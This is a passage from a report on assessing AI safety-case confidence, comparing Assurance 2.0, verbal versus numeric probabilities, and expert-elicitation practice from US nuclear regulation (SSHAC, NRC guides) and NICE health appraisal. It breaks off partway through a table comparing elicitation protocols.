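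Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 avoids the NASA counterexamples. Reviewers first check that every subclaim is well supported, so an argument with one hopeless subclaim is stopped before any confidence is calculated. The method also multiplies the result by the confidence that the hazard list is complete. In the second example, the overall confidence is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and less than 0.1% when it is 0.1%.

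The reply works for extreme cases, but less well for a weak subclaim that passes the first check. If 19 equally important hazards have 95% confidence and one has 60%, the average is still 93%, so a reviewer has to look at the parts as well as the total. Bloomfield and Rushby also support their method with derivations and worked examples, whereas Graydon and Holloway wanted evidence that ordinary analysts get trustworthy results. For the earlier techniques, Graydon and Holloway had found only two tests, an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts.

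Still, a counterexample shows only that a technique can fail, not that reviewers do better without it. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different people reach similar results for the same argument, and whether systems with higher assessed confidence have fewer accidents. Researchers could run the same checks on written verdicts.

### The case for numbers

People interpret words for probability differently. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave percentages for 19 phrases. "Realistic possibility" produced the widest spread of answers, although British officials define it as 40% to 50%. Some people contradicted themselves when they saw the same pair of phrases twice. The respondents were volunteers, but professional bodies disagree too. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely"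 means 66% to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66% to 100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and 60% to 90% at NATO.

Words for small probabilities matter most in a safety case. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people took "rare" to mean 10% on average. In the invented example, a developer might describe safeguard failures as "rare", meaning 1%. A regulator who took the word to mean 10% would conclude that the risk was exactly at the limit.

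Publishing a table of definitions helps only a little. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that giving people the IPCC's table made their interpretations only slightly more consistent, and that people tended to overestimate low probabilities. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, note that readers often ignore such tables. One of the formats they tested puts the range in brackets after the phrase, so readers don't have to look it up. The usual scales are also too coarse for catastrophic risks. The IPCC's lowest category covers everything below 1%, so a risk of 1 in 200 and a risk of 1 in a million get the same label.

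Words can also keep people from noticing that they disagree. Two executives may both sign a report that rates a risk "low" when one means 1 in 1,000 and the other means 1 in 20. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which people interpreted "fair chance" differently, with disastrous results. If the planners had used numbers, they would have seen that they disagreed, though not who was right. People also can't put "low" into the formula for overall risk, or check afterwards whether events rated "low" happened as often as the raters expected.

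These advantages require people to give numbers for questions specific enough to dispute, which is easier for a single component than for the safety of a whole system. The numbers don't have to be accurate to a decimal place.

### Ranges and conservative bounds

A developer that can't justify a single probability can give a range, which statisticians call an imprecise probability. The range should be as wide as the evidence requires. Suppose the confidence in each of the seven components is between 95% and 99%, and nobody knows how they depend on one another. The confidence in the whole claim could then be anywhere from 65% to 99%, and multiplying seven best guesses together would have hidden that uncertainty.

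For each range, the developer would have to record both ends, the evidence for each, and whether the ends are absolute limits or the true value could fall outside them. It would also have to state its assumptions about dependence. A regulator could then require the case to succeed at the unfavourable end. Otherwise, a developer with a wide range could argue from whichever end it prefers.

A conservative bound needs less detail. The developer states the lowest confidence it can defend and the greatest harm that could follow if the argument is wrong, with reasons for both. The earlier calculation did this by assuming that safeguards might stop nobody, and it worked because the harm was clearly limited to one event a year. The most extreme risks may have no useful limit. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a release had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the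 severity would appear to be infinite, and no achievable level of confidence would be enough.

Their answer is a principle from British safety regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer may stop reducing a risk when the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The developer would have to record which further safeguards it considered, what each would have cost, and why it rejected them. The record is useful, but judging that a cost is disproportionate still involves some estimate of how much risk the safeguard would remove.

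### Recording doubts and answering them

Assurance 2.0 leaves the numbers until last. Once the developer has set out the argument, reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the step from the evidence to the claim. In the seven-day example, one defeater is that staff might not follow the emergency procedure under pressure, even though the drill went well. Until someone resolves this defeater, the claim about shutting the system down is unsupported, and so is every claim that relies on it, including the main one.

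The developer can refute a defeater with evidence or change the system to remove the problem. It can also accept a residual doubt, but has to show that the risk is negligible. Bloomfield and Rushby recognize that individually minor doubts could matter together. They write of unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool that "10 might be OK, but not 100".

The written record would list every doubt, the claim it affects, the answer and its supporting evidence, and the reason for accepting any doubt that remains unresolved. People whose job is to find faults should contribute to it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends using challengers from inside and outside the company, and cites a missile defence system in which external reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. A challenger could have asked Anthropic whether its classifiers ran on contractor traffic, a question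 that a calculation would not have raised.

Assurance 2.0 still requires judged probabilities. Calling a residual doubt negligible is a judgment about likelihood and harm, and "negligible" is as vague as "low". The paper adds that the method gives no procedure for assessing these risks, and that there may be no convincing way to assess them for entirely new kinds of attack. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors attach a number to each residual doubt, with a written justification, which makes the judgment easier to challenge.

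Feakins and colleagues recommend a mostly qualitative approach. The developer keeps a hazard log, which lists each hazard and what staff have done about it, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In one of their examples, a model has learned about dangerous weapons from its training data. The developer can't remove all of this knowledge, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and records the remaining risk. An auditor can question the named owner, but unless the owner also records an estimate of how large the remaining risk is, the auditor can check only that somebody accepted it.

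### Separating evidence from ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability describes AI catastrophes poorly because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance. He illustrates this with a six-sided die on which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. If the hidden faces have stars in the same proportion, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you have firm evidence for only one star, so what Lohn calls your Belief is 1/6. Up to four faces could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6, and the gap between Belief and Plausibility represents what you don't know.

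For a safety case, this would mean asking experts to rate separately the strength of the evidence that a safeguard will fail and of the evidence that it won't. The developer would record three shares that add up to 1: evidence for failure, evidence against it, and ignorance. Suppose one expert gives 0.05, 0.95 and 0, and another gives 0.005, 0.095 and 0.9. Lohn's method divides the evidence for failure by all the evidence, so both answers become a probability of 5%. But the Plausibility of failure, which also counts ignorance, is 5% for the first expert and 90.5% for the second, whose answer suggests that more tests are needed.

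The questions look more useful than the arithmetic for combining the answers. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give conflicting and sometimes paradoxical results, and that experts may estimate these figures no more accurately than they estimate probabilities. Half of the techniques that Graydon and Holloway examined use the same family of theory, including the one that gave such different scores when they merged hazards. A regulator would also have to decide whether Belief or Plausibility must be below the limit. Few new AI systems could pass if it chose Plausibility, because ignorance alone would keep the figure high.

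A safety case should still state its confidence as a number, but as a range with the doubts listed beside it, and high confidence alone should never be enough for approval. Suppose the developer in the invented example claims 0.05 added events a year and puts its confidence in the argument between 90% and 98%. The overall risk is then 0.145 added events a year at 90% confidence and 0.069 at 98%, and the case meets the limit only if the confidence is at least about 94.7%. The developer's range includes values on both sides of that threshold, so the regulator can't tell from the range whether the case meets the limit. But if the largest doubt on the list is whether the red team was as capable as real attackers, the regulator knows what to ask the developer to test next.

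## What does nuclear risk assessment require of expert judgment?

In the 1980s, two groups estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear power plants in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 sites for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, covered most of the same sites. Both groups produced hazard curves, which show how many times a year, on average, shaking at a site will exceed any given strength. Large earthquakes are so rare in the region that both groups relied heavily on expert judgment.

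At most sites the two mean curves differed significantly, with consequences for policy in several areas. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) points out that the medians were much closer. For example, suppose four experts expect damaging shaking 1, 2, 3 and 4 times in 100,000 years. If a fifth expert says 5, the mean and median are both 3. If the fifth says 100, the median is still 3, but the mean is 22. The mean can therefore depend on whom the organisers invite and how they treat one unusual answer.

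The Livermore study questioned experts individually. EPRI put geoscientists into teams to describe where earthquakes might start, while its own analysts combined models of how the shaking would spread. Several years of further research never fully explained the gap between the two studies' results. In 1993 the NRC, EPRI and the Department of Energy set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better method. The seven-member committee concluded that results differed mainly because of procedure rather than earth science, and did not try to decide which study was right. It also warned that independent reviewers can find procedural mistakes harder to spot than technical ones.

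### The centre, body and range

SSHAC distinguished four kinds of agreement among experts. They might all believe in the same value, or in the same probability distribution. They might instead agree that a combined distribution represents the panel's views, or those of the whole scientific community. SSHAC aimed for the last kind, which doesn't require any expert to give up their own opinion.

NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) calls for a probability distribution that represents the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range runs from the distribution's lower limit to its upper limit. The people who build the distribution must leave out any interpretation they consider indefensible and explain why, rather than give it a tiny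 weight to look inclusive.

In its 2024 guide to expert elicitation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the target slightly differently, as the technical community's views. The two can differ, since a popular view may have little evidence behind it. The guide also quotes a warning that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. For example, if three of ten AI experts think a safeguard will fail, the chance of failure is not necessarily 30%. The share also depends on who counts as an AI expert, which is less settled than who counts as a seismologist.

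No quantitative test can show that a study has captured the centre, body and range. According to the NRC, confidence has to come from how faithfully the team followed the process and from the reviewers' endorsement. The procedure can therefore protect a regulator from a badly chosen panel or a careless summary, but not from an error that the whole field shares.

### Separate roles and four levels of effort

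Budnitz and colleagues found that confusion about experts' roles often caused trouble. In the scheme that developed from their work, a resource expert presents data and their limitations impartially, without saying what the data imply for the final answer. A proponent argues for a particular model and defends it under questioning. Evaluators judge the competing models, and integrators turn that evaluation into a distribution.

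In the 2018 version, one team handles both evaluation and integration, and proponents have no say in how much weight their models get. In the 2024 version, proponents make the probability judgments themselves, and technical integrators combine them. This gives advocacy more room to influence the probabilities, but it is easier to use when there are no rival models to choose from, such as when estimating the chance that an operator makes a mistake.

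One person may fill several roles if everyone knows which role that person is playing at the time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that some scientists who presented their own models as proponents revealed specific weaknesses in them, and a few proposed that the team not adopt them. But the NRC cautioned in 2024 that people find it hard to switch completely between roles.

Experts must also speak for themselves rather than for their employers, and disclose any conflict of interest. Under the 2024 guide, organisers should not question employees of the company applying for a licence, or people it substantially supports, unless their knowledge is unique in the field. All 16 respondents to Anthropic's survey on automated research were its own staff, so the survey would need that exception. Anthropic could argue that only its staff had used the unreleased model, but giving outsiders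 access to a model is easier than giving them decades of experience at a particular plant.

SSHAC defined four levels of study, which differ in how many people take part and how much they interact.

| Level | Who makes the judgments | Workshops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team of integrators | None required |
| 2 | A small team that also consults resource experts and proponents | Up to two |
| 3 | A larger team with a lead integrator | At least three |
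| 4 | A panel of evaluators, with a facilitator who combines their views | At least three, for all participants |

The goal is the same at every level, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects a higher level to be more likely to capture the full range of defensible views. The regulator should help choose the level. In its 2024 guide, the NRC dropped the numbered levels for general use and told organisers to match the effort to the question's safety significance and complexity, the amount of disagreement, and the resources available. A small study may combine roles or meetings but must still carry out every step.

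### The ten steps

The NRC had used expert judgment well beyond earthquakes before it wrote a general guide. NUREG-1150, its large study of severe reactor accidents, used experts on questions such as how an accident would progress and how much radioactive material would escape. (NUREG is the NRC's label for its technical reports.) NUREG-1563, from 1996, set out acceptable ways to question experts about the disposal of nuclear waste. The general guide, NUREG-2255, came out in 2024 and covers subjects that have no guide of their own. It draws on three trial projects, on fire damage to electrical cables, mistakes by reactor operators, and leaking valves.

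Before starting, the organisers must establish that they need an elicitation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that collecting data is preferable where possible, and that nobody should choose elicitation simply to save money. It also tells its own licensing staff that when a company's submission contains inadequate evidence or reasoning, they should ask for more information instead of filling the gap with their own judgment. This matters most for systems such as the one that shuts down a reactor. An AI regulator could apply the same rule to a safety case that cites "expert assessment" where the developer could have run a test.

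The first three steps are to define the problem, choose the panel and write a project plan. The definition includes boundary conditions, the assumptions that every answer depends on. The guide suggests four to six proponents, because workshops become hard to manage with more than six or seven. The valve project needed several kinds of expertise, and its experts answered nearly every question, including those outside their fields. They then rated their own expertise in each area from 1 to 5. The project team did not think these ratings solved the problem. The NRC now recommends either finding people who are comfortable with all the areas or narrowing the question, and AI panels face the same choice.

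In steps four to six, the organisers assemble the data, make sure everyone understands the questions, and train the panel. Experts should have the data at least a month before the first workshop, but in the valve project, important design information arrived about a week before the interviews. Experts should learn about common biases before they see the data, so that they don't anchor on it.

The NRC believes that getting everyone to answer the same question is probably the biggest challenge. In the project on operators' mistakes, the question was how likely a condition was to lead to a failure, but several experts estimated how often the condition occurred. The organisers explained the difference repeatedly, but one expert still misread the question, and the lead integrator left that person's answer out. In the valve project, the experts all used the term "common cause failure" in their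 individual interviews, and only discovered in the workshop that they meant different things by it. A familiar term such as "uplift" could cause the same problem in an AI panel.

Experts also had difficulty with very small probabilities. The valve experts had to estimate failure rates of about one in 100 million per hour, or less. In the project on operators' mistakes, where the probabilities were typically below 1 in 100, some participants left questions blank, and one said of the numbers, "I had no idea what they actually meant". Further training helped them explain their reasoning and give more consistent answers. Training examples should be about as rare as the events being estimated. The fire project asked its panel to practise by predicting results at the 2012 Olympics, but several members refused because they thought the exercise was irrelevant.

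Step seven is the elicitation. In one workshop the panel examines the data, and in another the proponents present their judgments, challenge each other and revise their judgments. To reduce anchoring, the guide recommends asking for extremes before best estimates. The interviewer asks for the highest plausible value, then tells the expert to imagine that the true value was 10% or 15% higher. If the expert can explain how that might happen, the upper limit was too low.

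Even a well-planned study can run out of time. The fire panel had to estimate how likely damaged cables were to set off equipment by accident, and how long the unwanted operation would last. It spent most of its time on the first question and produced only two distributions for the second, one for alternating current and one for direct current. It treated the parameters of both distributions as exactly known, which its reviewers thought probably understated the uncertainty.

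### Combining the answers

In step eight, the technical integrators combine the individual judgments and present a preliminary result to the panel at a third workshop. They also have to assess how much disagreements between experts affect the intended decision.

NUREG-1829, a 2008 study, shows why the method of combining expert estimates matters. It estimated how often a pipe or another part would break and let out the water that cools a reactor. Large breaks are too rare to estimate from operating records alone, so the NRC asked 12 experts to estimate frequencies for six sizes of break, both at the time and as plants aged. For their main results, the analysts combined the answers with a geometric mean, the twelfth root of the product of the 12 estimates. Arithmetic means gave considerably higher average and upper estimates. The study's frequencies then became the basis for a proposal about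 which pipe breaks should be subject to the strictest requirements for emergency cooling systems.

The gap can be very large when one expert disagrees with the rest. Suppose 11 experts put the yearly chance of a break at 1 in 10 million and the twelfth says 1 in 10,000. The two averages are

arithmetic mean = (11 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁴) / 12 ≈ 8.4 × 10⁻⁶,

geometric mean = ((10⁻⁷)¹¹ × 10⁻⁴)^(1/12) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁷.

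The arithmetic mean is about 47 times the geometric mean, which stays close to most of the panel's estimates. The arithmetic mean treats each expert as equally likely to be right, so the one expert with a much higher estimate has far more effect on the result.

The same choice could change the result in the invented AI case, where the limit is a 10% chance that safeguards fail. If one expert says 1% and another says 25%, the case fails using the arithmetic mean (13%) but passes using the geometric mean (5%).

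The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not prescribe a method for combining experts' probabilities. It cites research by Stephen Hora, who found that geometric combination works best when experts are independent and well calibrated, but gets worse relative to equal-weight averaging as they become more alike or less well calibrated. Most experts in Cooke's archive were poorly calibrated, and AI specialists read much of the same research. A developer that wants to use a geometric mean in a safety case should therefore have to report the arithmetic mean too, and should choose between the two means before seeing the experts' answers.

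### Documentation

The ninth step is documentation, although the organisers have to keep records throughout. The final report must describe the process and explain any shortcuts. It must list all the data the panel considered, including data the panel did not use, and show how the panel used the rest. A reader can then check whether the organisers left out evidence against the panel's conclusions. The report must also contain the assumptions, the reasoning behind each judgment, any important calculations, possible sources of bias, and replies to reviewers' comments.

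The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires organisers to preserve each expert's input, even after combining the answers, and to identify the expert by name and background. If experts revise their judgments during or after the workshop, the record should give the reason. Readers should interpret a change from 20% to 5% differently if the expert learned of a new test than if a senior colleague disagreed. Naming experts makes it easier to question them or find a conflict of interest, but it might also make some of them more cautious about giving an alarming answer, particularly if their employer will read it.

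The sponsors of the 1997 report wanted a way to reduce the weight of an outlying view that persisted after discussion, so that it could not determine the whole result. The 2024 guide requires integrators to document how they treated outliers and how this affected the intended use of the result. When views are far apart, integrators should publish each one so that analysts can try it in their calculations. Reviewers of the fire project similarly warned against discarding unusual test results on statistical grounds alone, because they may reveal something real that the models omit.

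The two NRC guides differ on early drafts. In 2018 the NRC advised teams not to document their preliminary models in detail in the project report, because people who have worked hard on a write-up may be reluctant to change it. But an auditor needs to know what the experts thought before they heard from each other. Someone other than the experts could record their first answers, which would address both concerns.

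The panel should say how long its results are likely to remain valid and what would make them out of date. The experts discuss this in the first and last workshops. SSHAC hoped that hazard results would stay stable for five to ten years unless significant new information appeared. To update a hazard study, analysts first do a small Level 1 study that includes the new evidence and compare its results with the existing ones. They may then replace the old study, revise the part that has changed, or leave the old study as it is.

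Estimates about AI go out of date much sooner. The biosecurity estimates described earlier needed a condition for early review as well as an expiry date, because a model passed the virology test years before most of the experts expected. For example, the record could have required a new panel as soon as any model passed the test.

### Reviewers who attend from the start

The tenth step, participatory peer review, runs alongside the other nine. The organisers choose the reviewers when they choose the panel. The reviewers comment on the project plan, the data and the training materials, attend the workshops, and give written or spoken feedback after each one. During a workshop they may talk to the organisers every evening, so that the team can correct problems the next morning.

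Reviewers check both the technical work and the procedure. They ask whether the panel overlooked data or models, and whether it justified what it included and left out. They do not have to agree with the numbers. Their final comments become part of the published report. In an earthquake study, they must also send the sponsor a closure letter stating whether the project followed the required process and whether the team adequately defended and documented its technical judgments. The NRC does not consider the review complete without this letter.

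METR reviewed Anthropic's survey only after the company had published its conclusion, when it was too late to change the answer options. A reviewer who had seen a draft of the survey could have asked for better answer options and listened to the follow-up conversations.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledges that reviewers who spend months with a project may come to see it as their own. It tells them to remain independent and stay out of the technical judgments, but it has no way to measure whether they succeed. The valve project had no formal reviewer. An NRC employee who had helped write the guide followed the work closely and performed the role, although the NRC was also the sponsor.

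The two guides also give different advice about disagreement among reviewers. In earthquake studies, the chair of the review panel is responsible for reaching a consensus. Under the 2024 guide, reviewers should report their disagreements without trying to resolve them. The second approach suits AI better, because a regulator would want to know if one reviewer in three rejected the method.

Regulators can attend workshops as observers, staying out of the technical discussion and asking questions or raising concerns at the end of the day. The NRC has found that this makes its later reviews more efficient. But observers can still influence the experts. In the valve project, NRC staff joined the discussion to explain how they would use the results, and the experts felt under pressure.

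### Checks on the finished risk model

Experts' estimates become inputs to a larger probabilistic risk assessment, which analysts check separately. NUREG-1855, the NRC's guide to uncertainty in these assessments, distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty is about the value of an input, such as how often a valve fails. Model uncertainty is about how to represent a process that experts understand differently. Completeness uncertainty is about what the analysis leaves out. Analysts look for the assumptions that could change the decision and test reasonable alternatives to them.

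Anthropic's contractor lapse belongs in the third category. Widening the range around the measured failure rate would not have revealed that the filters were off for some users.

Outside specialists also review the risk model against each requirement of an industry standard and record its significant shortcomings as findings. The plant's owner corrects the model, and an independent team can close a finding if it agrees that the correction is adequate. If the owner uses the model in an application to the NRC while a finding is still open, it has to explain why the finding doesn't affect the result. In its review, METR graded its objections, but nobody had the job of deciding whether Anthropic's next report had resolved them.

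The NRC also keeps its own simplified risk models of U.S. reactors. Its analysts can use them to examine an event or question a plant owner's figures without relying entirely on the owner's model. This helps them check the structure and arithmetic of the owner's model, but the two models may share data or assumptions, so similar results do not prove that either is right.

These guides are not binding, since legal requirements appear only in statutes, regulations, licences and orders, and a company that follows the SSHAC process has no guarantee that the NRC will accept its results. The guides may also change soon. In May 2025 a presidential order directed the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale within 18 months, a deadline that fell in November 2026. The reasons for keeping experts' answers and involving reviewers early would still hold if a particular NUREG were withdrawn,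 but anyone who cites one as current should check its status first.

### Cost, time and false agreement

A full study requires three workshops of up to three days each, a panel, integrators, reviewers and people to assemble the data. In 2012, after the Fukushima disaster, the NRC asked every operating nuclear plant in the country to re-evaluate its earthquake hazard. Diablo Canyon in California and Palo Verde in Arizona completed their studies of earthquake sources three years later, in 2015. An AI developer might replace its model several times in that period.

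Smaller studies are possible. The valve project held its first round of interviews by video and brought the experts together only once. But scaling down can reduce quality. One valve expert who joined the group meeting remotely had trouble hearing the discussion and sometimes lost the connection.

Sharing the work would save more effort. Seismologists often build one regional model and then adapt it to individual sites. AI developers could share one careful estimate of how many people attempt a given kind of attack and how long they persist, since these figures depend only partly on whose model the attackers use. Each company would then need new judgments only about its own model and safeguards. A shared estimate would also stop a developer from choosing a panel of experts likely to favor it, although a mistake in the estimate would affect every safety case that used it.

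Critics of group methods worry that discussion makes experts agree without making them more accurate. People may defer to a confident colleague or get tired, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists false consensus and groupthink among the dangers. It addresses these mainly by not requiring experts to agree. Experts take turns presenting their views, the facilitator draws out their assumptions, and the final distribution has to include the remaining disagreement. Some convergence is still desirable. The valve experts' answers became comparable when they settled on one meaning of "common cause failure".

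This answer is only partly convincing. The panel still has to agree on what the wider community believes, and it may underestimate how much that community disagrees. The facilitator must also resolve technical disputes, and this could easily turn into pressure to compromise. Keeping the experts' first, private answers would let an auditor see how much their answers converged, and whether new evidence or a corrected misunderstanding explained the change.

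It is also unclear how well bias training works. In 2018 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote that the most effective way to counter cognitive biases is to make experts aware of them and encourage them to resist. Its 2024 guide reported that awareness seems to have little effect, citing published experiments and its authors' observations of several projects. A developer should therefore get little credit for saying that its panel received bias training. The 2024 guide does recommend practice questions with known answers, but only for training, not for weighting the experts as in Cooke's classical model. An AI regulator could at least require developers to publish their experts' scores on such questions.

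## How does health technology appraisal test expert judgment?

NICE appraises a new medicine before the health service in England has to pay for it. The company that makes the medicine builds a computer model of what it will cost and how much health it will add, and submits the model with its evidence. An External Assessment Group (EAG), a team of analysts independent of the company, checks the model and can change and rerun it. A committee then decides whether to recommend the medicine. If it does, the health service normally has three months to start funding it.

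The main result of the model is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER:

ICER = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs.

A QALY (quality-adjusted life year) is one year in full health, so two years at half health also count as one. In its manual, NICE (2022) sets no exact maximum for the ICER. Below £25,000 per QALY, the committee normally bases its decision on the estimate. Above that, it also has to consider how certain the estimate is, and above £35,000 the company needs an increasingly strong case. These figures were £20,000 and £30,000 until NICE updated the manual in March 2026.

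The company must submit a working copy of its model in Excel, R or another standard program, with full access to the code. NICE and the EAG have 21 days to request clarification and further analyses, and the company has 14 days to reply. Stakeholders such as patient groups can also request the working model if they sign a confidentiality agreement. They may run it only to test its reliability, and must delete it once NICE publishes its guidance. NICE then publishes the company's submission, the EAG's report, and the questions and answers, with confidential parts removed. METR could read and criticise Anthropic's questionnaire, but an EAG can also replace a figure it doubts and see how much the result changes.

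### Survival after the trial ends

Many of the most important judgments are about how long patients will live after a trial stops following them. Statisticians fit a curve to the trial's survival data and extend it over the patients' lifetimes. Several curves may fit the data well but predict very different survival in later years, especially in cancer and rare diseases. Companies therefore consult clinicians, and Forsyth (2025) describes two common ways of doing this. In one, clinicians pick the curve they find most plausible. In the other, they predict how many patients will be alive at a certain time, and analysts see which curve comes closest. Both methods are open to bias, and a clinician who picks from a set of curves may also choose the least bad one without believing any of them.

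An invented medicine shows how much can depend on the answer. In a two-year trial, 60% of patients on the new medicine survive, compared with 50% on standard care. Let s be the share of these survivors who are still alive three years later, at year five. Records show that s is 40% for standard care. Nobody has taken the new medicine for that long, so experts have to estimate s for it. If the death rate is constant after year two, a survivor lives on average for another

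L = −3 / ln s

years, which is 3.27 years on standard care. Suppose that each of these years is worth 0.75 QALYs, and that the medicine adds 0.1 QALYs during the trial and £45,000 to the cost of treating a patient. The number of QALYs gained per patient is then

0.1 + 0.75 × (0.6 × L − 0.5 × 3.27).

| Share of two-year survivors alive at year five (s) | Average further years of life (L) | QALYs gained | ICER |
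|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.3 | 0.35 | £130,000 |
| 50% | 4.3 | 0.82 | £55,000 |
| 60% | 5.9 | 1.51 | £30,000 |
| 70% | 8.4 | 2.66 | £17,000 |

The company's clinicians estimate that s is 60%, which gives an ICER of £30,000. The EAG objects that the trial contains no evidence that the medicine keeps working that long. It reruns the model with s at 50% and gets £55,000. If the benefit disappears when the trial ends, s is 40% and the ICER is £130,000. The trial data are the same in every row, so the decision depends on s, which nobody has observed.

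The committee could reject the medicine, or the company could lower its price to make up for doubt about the judgment. At the EAG's figure of 50%, the extra cost would have to fall from £45,000 to about £28,700 to bring the ICER down to £35,000. An AI regulator has no price to negotiate, but it could respond to similar doubt by asking for stronger safeguards or narrower access.

NICE expects companies to show results for several assumptions about how long a medicine's benefit lasts. For example, it might fade over time, last only while patients take the medicine, or continue after they stop. Companies should also check whether their predictions make clinical and biological sense, and compare them with outside data, such as records of earlier patients. In its manual, NICE warns that a curve probably understates the uncertainty if its predictions don't become less certain further into the future.

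### What NICE asks of elicitation

NICE accepts expert elicitation when there are no suitable data from trials, other studies or patient registries, or when the committee considers it appropriate in light of the other evidence. It warns that elicited evidence is highly uncertain and open to bias, whatever the method. It prefers structured methods because they are meant to reduce bias and give some idea of the uncertainty. Companies that use them should follow an existing protocol and report how they chose the experts and combined their answers.

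The manual distinguishes elicitation from expert opinion, which covers clinicians' and patients' comments on any aspect of an appraisal. Opinion can support or contradict the data, but it doesn't need a probability distribution. Anthropic's survey on automated research would probably count as opinion under this distinction.

NICE's list of changes for 2025 and 2026 covers health inequalities, medical devices and the higher cost-effectiveness range, but not elicitation. Its Decision Support Unit (DSU) gives more detailed advice in technical documents that explain how to carry out the methods in the manual. One of these, TSD 26, contains what Forsyth calls the first method designed specifically for eliciting long-term survival.

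Survival needs its own method partly because any estimate of survival also implies a death rate. Suppose an expert predicts that 50% of patients will be alive after five years and 48% after ten. Each figure may sound reasonable, but together they imply that only one in 25 of those alive at year five will die in the next five years. An expert who sees this may want to revise one of them.

The committee wants stronger evidence when a medicine will cost the health service a great deal, and it may accept more uncertainty for rare diseases, for children, and for innovative and complex technologies, where good evidence is hard to produce. Making the same allowance for innovative and complex technologies would be a mistake in AI safety, because people who have never used a dangerous AI model may be at risk from it. In health, the risk falls mostly on people who hope to benefit, and too strict a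 standard could deny them a useful treatment.

### A reference protocol, and how little evidence supports it

Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, tried to establish which methods health bodies should use. They found 16 sets of guidelines, none of them written for health decisions. The guidelines all agreed on only a few points, such as breaking complex quantities into simpler ones, using five to ten experts, testing the questions first, and asking experts for their reasons. The team searched for evidence on five disputed choices, ran experiments, and discussed a draft with about 30 people from health bodies, industry and universities.

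The resulting protocol is often called the MRC protocol because the Medical Research Council funded the work. It calls for at least five experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject rather than of statistics. They should hold a range of views and not have helped to design the exercise. The organisers should record any conflicts of interest. Bojke and colleagues prefer to identify experts by their research or known experience rather than by recommendation, because people may recommend colleagues who think as they do.

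Questions should be about things an expert could observe. A clinician can imagine 100 patients and say how many will be alive in five years, but few could give a sensible value for a regression coefficient. If two quantities are related, the organisers can ask for one given the other. For example, they can ask how many patients will be alive at ten years if 60 are alive at five.

Experts also have to separate their own uncertainty from differences between patients. A doctor who says that patients live for between six months and ten years is describing how much patients vary. The model needs a range for the doctor's uncertainty about average survival, which might be only three to four years. The same confusion could easily arise in an AI panel. An expert who says that attackers persist for between one day and one year may be describing how much attackers vary, and may be quite sure of the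 average.

Each expert answers individually before any discussion, face to face with a facilitator if possible. In a common technique called "chips and bins", the facilitator divides the possible values into ranges, and the expert spreads a fixed number of chips over them. If the expert puts 6 of 20 chips on "50% to 60% alive", that range gets a probability of 30%. The organisers fit a smooth distribution to each expert's chips, and usually average the distributions with equal weights. They should also find out why the experts disagree, and ask specialists who took no part to review the results.

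Bojke and colleagues found empirical evidence for almost none of the possible choices of method, and their own experiments supplied some. Participants watched simulated patients respond to treatments, so the researchers could calculate what each participant should have concluded. Chips and bins was about as accurate as asking for particular points of the distribution, such as the median. Participants who revised their answers after seeing a summary of the group's answers were no more or less accurate than those who did not, which casts some doubt on the repeated rounds of the Delphi method. However, the medical problem was abstract, and the experiments could not reproduce the years of experience that clinicians draw on when they estimate real survival.

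The protocol is therefore better evidence of what careful practitioners consider reasonable than of what works. It leaves many choices open, but anyone who departs from it should explain why and show how much the departure changes the results.

*Experiences of structured elicitation for model based cost-effectiveness analyses*, by Soares, Sharples and colleagues, reviews 21 elicitations that supplied numbers for cost-effectiveness models. In one pilot, a group that had to reach consensus gave a longer time for half of all wounds to heal than for 70% of them to heal, which is impossible. In another study, an expert wrote "I don't know, this isn't my area of research" next to an extremely confident estimate. A third study used eight seed questions to weight its experts, as in Cooke's classical model, and 17 of the 19 received no weight. The researchers were uncomfortable about discarding so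 much information, but the result may also mean that most of the panel was badly calibrated.

None of the 21 studies reported what share of the invited experts took part. That matters because experts who decline may have different views from those who accept. SaferAI did publish how many experts it invited to its ransomware panel.

### Choosing between protocols

A task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, compared five protocols in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024). The table gives the main differences.

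| Protocol | Contact between experts | Combined answer | Where it may fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF (Sheffield elicitation framework) | Discussion with a facilitator, after private answers | The group agrees on one distribution | Little evidence exists, so experts need to learn from each other |
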